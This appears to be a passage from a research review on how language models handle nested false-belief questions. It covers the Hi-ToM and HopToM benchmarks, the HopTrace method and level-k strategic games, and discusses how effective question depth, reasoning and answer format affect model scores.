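Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several with similar models that answer more directly. The results on Hi-ToM were mixed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 55%, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-V3. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 59% to 68% and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 56% to 48%.

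Gong and colleagues think that long reasoning lowers accuracy on complex questions of this kind. When they raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy fell from 84% to 69%. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors were in very long responses, peaking at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When they forced Qwen3-8B to stop reasoning after a set length and answer, its score rose from 48% to as much as 71%.

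A limit on response length may explain some of this. Where they could, Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is roughly 8,000 characters of English, about the length at which DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated. Some of those responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer, and forcing an earlier answer would fix that.

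They also found that removing the 15 answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 55% to 69%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning got slightly worse. They think reasoning models look for an option they can justify instead of working out the answer. The traces they show support this, but checking 15 options also takes up space. Asking for some reasoning before the answer can still help on Hi-ToM, as chain-of-thought prompting raised Qwen3-32B, with its built-in reasoning switched off, from 53% to 65%.

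De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude, several tests from psychology and some altered false-belief stories. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off completely. It made no mistakes on the Imposing Memory Task with reasoning on, and scored 92% with reasoning off. On the altered stories, the averages were 71% with reasoning and 50% without.

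In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, run without reasoning, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it can already reach, rather than giving it a new kind of theory of mind. Their tests are small, and nearly every model failed two of the altered stories with or without reasoning.

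Neither study settles whether reasoning helps a model follow four nested beliefs. De Haan and colleagues did not run Hi-ToM, and very few of the fourth-order questions that Gong and colleagues used require every layer. On a test that You and colleagues built to require every layer, extended reasoning improved the models' answers considerably.

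## The 2026 audit and a test in which every layer counts

A question can name four people and still depend on a single event in the story. You and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, therefore count events instead of names. Suppose Amy, Ben and Carol see a cake in a box. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben watch the cake go into a basket. Then Ben leaves, and Amy watches it go into a crate. The question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. You and colleagues build up the chain of beliefs one name at a time, and for each part they look for the latest event that settles it:

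| Part of the chain | Latest event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What Amy thinks | Amy sees the move to the crate | the crate |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks | Amy and Ben see the move to the basket | the basket |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | all three see the cake in the box | the box |

The number of distinct events is the question's effective order, which here is 3. If all three people had watched every move together, the last move would determine every belief in the question, so its effective order would be 1. An event only counts if the people in the chain know who else saw it. If Ben had secretly watched the last move through a window, he would know the cake is in the crate, but Amy would still think he thinks it is in the basket.

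A question is full-order if its effective order equals its order, as in this example. Some shortcuts can still work on such questions. Here, Carol really does think the cake is in the box, so someone who ignores Amy and Ben also gets the right answer. You and colleagues acknowledge that answers can coincide like this and check for it separately.

### How deep the older questions go

You and colleagues audited Hi-ToM using the script's logs of who did what, so the errors in its answer keys don't affect the result.

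| Order | Average effective order | Full-order questions | Answer matches a shorter question's or the real location |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| Second | 1.40 | 40% | 67% |
| Third | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79% |
| Fourth | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85% |

Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions are full-order, all in stories where characters make claims about the object. Another 89 depend on one or two events. Just over half of the missing layers are missing because characters shared the event that had already settled an outer layer. A third are missing because characters left at different times but nobody moved the object in between. In the remaining cases, a single claim or statement settles several layers at once. Two other tests have the same problem. In ToMi, 36% of the second-order questions are full-order, and in ExploreToM, 7% are.

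The audit of MoToMQA is less reliable. Its stories are handwritten and have no logs, so a language model decided which event settles each part of a statement, and You and colleagues don't report that people checked its decisions. Many statements are also about wishes, intentions or feelings, which don't always go back to one event. The audit puts the average effective order at 1.00 at level 2 and only 2.00 at level 6. The average of 1.07 at level 3 implies that only one of the 14 statements at that level is full-order, and no statement above level 3 is. For 10 of the 21 true statements that are at least third-order, the story also gives the answer away by stating the nested mental state outright.

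A low effective order doesn't prove that GPT-4 or anyone else took a shortcut. A careful reader may still check each character in turn before concluding that they all saw the same thing, though a reader who skips the check gets the same score.

### HopToM

You and colleagues wrote the stories for their own test, HopToM, only after deciding who would see what and which event would settle each layer. The ten basic plots involve secret observers, lies, misunderstandings and people who find out late what somebody else knew. Each plot has ten variants with different names and objects, and each variant exists as a narrative and as a dialogue, which makes 200 texts.

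Every text comes with five full-order questions, one at each order from first to fifth, and four controls from second to fifth order. The 800 controls nest just as many beliefs in their wording, but most have a lower effective order, and in the others a shorter question has the same answer. Respondents answer in their own words. These are the percentages of full-order questions that four models got right with direct prompting:

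| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Every model scores much lower at fourth order than at first. Smaller differences mean little, because the 200 questions at each order come from only ten plots. You et al. also found a possible reason why scores don't keep falling at fifth order. In their stories, each deeper layer goes back to an earlier event, so a model that simply names an early location will sometimes be right.

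The depth of nesting can't be the only difficulty, since three of the models missed more than a quarter of the first-order questions. Models do much better on simpler stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses a test in which one character has a false belief about a colour and another knows the truth. The model has to say what the better-informed character thinks the other believes. The strongest models made no mistakes, but the correct answer is the same as what the mistaken character believes, so a model can get it right without considering the better-informed character.

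The models also did much better when they could reason first. On HopToM's narratives, their fourth-order average was 39.3% with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.5% with extended reasoning. At fifth order, the average with extended reasoning was 57.9%. So the 20% under direct prompting mostly shows how well models answer without reasoning first.

For Claude Opus 5.5, the answer format mattered even more. It got 35% of the full-order questions on the narratives right when they were open-ended, and 89% when You and colleagues offered seven options. Even if it made no mistakes at the other orders, it must have got at least 46% right at fourth order with the options. Over all questions on the narratives, Gemini 3 Flash gained ten points and GPT-6 Sol three, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost six. You and colleagues suggest that options provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but all four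 models had the same options, so that alone doesn't explain Claude's jump. Without a better explanation, Claude's open-ended score is weak evidence that it can't follow nested beliefs.

### Why the human scores don't settle who is better

You and colleagues also tested 20 people from a Chinese online panel, who each read three stories and answered all 27 questions. On full-order questions, they got 58.3% right at first order, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth. On the fourth-order controls, which are nominally of the same order but can be answered by a shallower route, they got 41.7% right, about six times their score on the full fourth-order questions. This agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found.

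The pilot can't be used to rank people against models, because the participants could not reread the stories, while the models had access to the text throughout. The participants missed four in ten first-order questions, so they had probably forgotten part of the plot. The fourth-order figure also comes from only 60 answers, of which 4 were right.

Comparing how fast scores fall with depth can also mislead. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models the first- to seventh-order questions that Jones and colleagues had used. The models' accuracy fell by about 0.4 points per order, compared with 1.7 points for people. But the gap between mental-state questions and controls changed direction from one order to the next, so Hou and colleagues don't treat the models' slower decline as evidence of better recursive reasoning.

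### Where wrong answers come from

You and colleagues also looked inside two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, as they answered HopToM questions directly. On full-order questions of second order or higher, both models got only 10% right when no obvious shortcut gave the right answer. When a shortcut did, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen3 got 56%. So some of HopToM's full-order questions still reward shortcuts.

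At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's matched the answer to a shorter part of the chain, as if the model had stopped at what Amy thinks Ben thinks. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models stopped early, because a story mentions only a few places and even a random wrong answer will often match the answer to a shorter question.

The researchers therefore blocked the model's access to one paragraph of the story while it answered, and measured how much less likely its original answer became. When that answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the event that determines the answer to the full question typically made the model's answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter part of the chain had little effect.

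When a wrong answer matched the correct answer to a shorter question, the pattern reversed. Hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, while hiding the paragraph with the correct event had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models had retrieved the event for a shallower belief. It doesn't explain why they picked that event, and larger models or models that reason at length may fail in other ways.

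Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe one form of such retrieval in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied simple stories in which two people each fill a container with a different drink. They found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct marks characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance, then uses these marks to look up the answer when it reaches the question. When they copied the mark for the answer from one story into another, the model named the wrong person's drink. These were first-order questions, which involve only one belief, whereas a nested question gives a model more chances to look up the wrong one.

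### Letting a program follow the chain

If models tend to pick the wrong event, it may help to have a program pick it instead. HopTrace, the method from You and colleagues that had also raised scores on Hi-ToM, does this. The model reads the story once and writes a record of each event, noting what changed, who saw it, who knew that others saw it, and who others wrongly believe saw it. A program then finds the latest record that settles each part of the chain and takes the answer from the last of these records.

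The table compares HopTrace to chain-of-thought prompting and two other methods on HopToM's 500 full-order narrative questions. The numbers are percentages averaged over the same four models, run without extended reasoning.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
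| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

With extended reasoning, HopTrace reached 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. It used about 4,200 tokens to answer all nine questions on a story, while TimeToM used 86,000 and RecToM 165,000 for five questions.

TimeToM gives the model a timeline of each character's beliefs. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecToM, which has the model reconstruct the story as Amy saw it, then that version as Ben would have seen it, and so on. The model then only has to answer where the cake is in the last version.

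The comparison may be unfair to RecToM. Lei and colleagues reported that it scored 98.5% on 400 Hi-ToM questions with Gemini 3 Flash, but You and colleagues got 67.5% when they ran it on Hi-ToM with the same model. They had adapted the prompts themselves, and the errors in the answer keys may explain part of the gap. HopToM also favors HopTrace, because the test's answers come from the same kind of records that HopTrace asks models to write.

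The experiments with parts of HopTrace are more informative than its lead. When You and colleagues replaced the models' records with correct ones, accuracy on 90 questions rose from 73% to 100%. The program applies the rule that defines the right answers, so correct records almost guaranteed a perfect score, but the result does mean that the remaining errors were in the records.

They also had the models, rather than the program, apply the rule to the records. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34%. GPT-6 Sol and Claude seem able to follow the chain once they have written down who saw what and know the rule, and their main trouble seems to be getting the records right. The other two have trouble with both steps.

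Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, found a similar result on other tests of beliefs and goals. When a program kept track of events, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88% on MMToM-QA, where people score 83%, and from 42% to 89% on MuMa-ToM, where people score 94%. They conclude that such tests mainly measure how well a model reads and keeps track of a story, rather than how well it reasons about beliefs.

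That distinction is harder to make for HopTrace. To record that Amy knows Ben saw the move, a model must already infer something about Amy's view of Ben. A model that gets this wrong has made a theory-of-mind error, even if the program does the rest.

HopToM is also a narrow test. Its stories are artificial, and its characters believe that something is in one place or another, with no degrees of certainty or partial trust in a friend. None of the four models that You and colleagues tested was among the strongest by December 2026.

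### The same problem in strategic games

Researchers can also use games to measure how deeply someone reasons about other people. In economists' level-k models, a level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Researchers infer a player's level from the move they make.

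We can infer a player's level of reasoning from their move only if each level leads to a different move. Suppose two players each claim part of a pot of ten coins, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player claims three, and a level-2 player claims seven again, so someone who claims seven may have reasoned two steps ahead or not at all. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) found this flaw in a negotiation game that earlier researchers had used to test language models.

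Four games published in August 2026 have a different move for each level from 0 to 9. In one, two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 if their number is exactly 2 below the opponent's. The moves for levels 0, 1 and 2 are 70, 68 and 66, and the pattern continues, so a model could keep subtracting 2 without thinking about the opponent.

In Ring 11–20, a model can't find the right move at every level by repeating the same subtraction. Five players in a circle each pick a number from 1 to 20. A player gets a bonus of 10 for picking exactly 3 below the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for picking exactly 7 above the neighbour on the right. The right moves from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that keeps subtracting 3 picks 8 at level 4, where the right move is 18.

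Some evidence, though mixed, suggests that models extrapolate in games. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 agents decide whether to join a shared project at a changing price. Past prices shouldn't affect the decision. When prices rose steadily, seeing three earlier rounds cut the typical gap between the number who joined and the theoretical optimum from 6.2 to 0.8. When prices jumped up and down, the gap stayed above 6 in one sequence but fell to 3.3 in another.

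Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They either described the opponent's level to the model or showed it 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some randomness. The table shows the lowest and highest percentage of correct moves among the four models, with past moves from the least random of three settings.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past moves |
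|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91 | 81–91 |
| All-pay auction | 54–93 | 10–18 |
| Nash demand game | 49–88 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87 | 55–66 |

Sonnet had the lowest score in every game when it knew the opponent's level. Its individual steps were correct, but against more sophisticated opponents it usually stopped one step early. The other three models got at least 71% right in Ring 11–20, which is good evidence that they can work through many levels without following a simple pattern. They didn't have to judge how deeply the opponent was thinking, though, because the prompt included that information.

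The low scores with past moves may result from the scoring rather than a failure to make that judgment. In the auction, both players pay their bids, which range from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. Under Zhang and Sarkar's formula, an opponent whose usual bid is 6 also bids 7 about 23% of the time and 8 about 9% of the time. They count only a bid of 7 as correct against this opponent, but it earns 2.1 on average, while a bid of 8 earns 3.0. All four models were within one level of the "correct" bid in at least 77% of trials, so they may often have chosen the better one.

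In the demand game, the two answers are further apart. Against an opponent who usually demands 14, the "correct" demand of 13 earns about 5.4, while a demand of 10 earns about 8.1. A player who can see the past moves also doesn't need to work out the opponent's level, because finding the best reply to those moves takes one step no matter how deeply the opponent was thinking.
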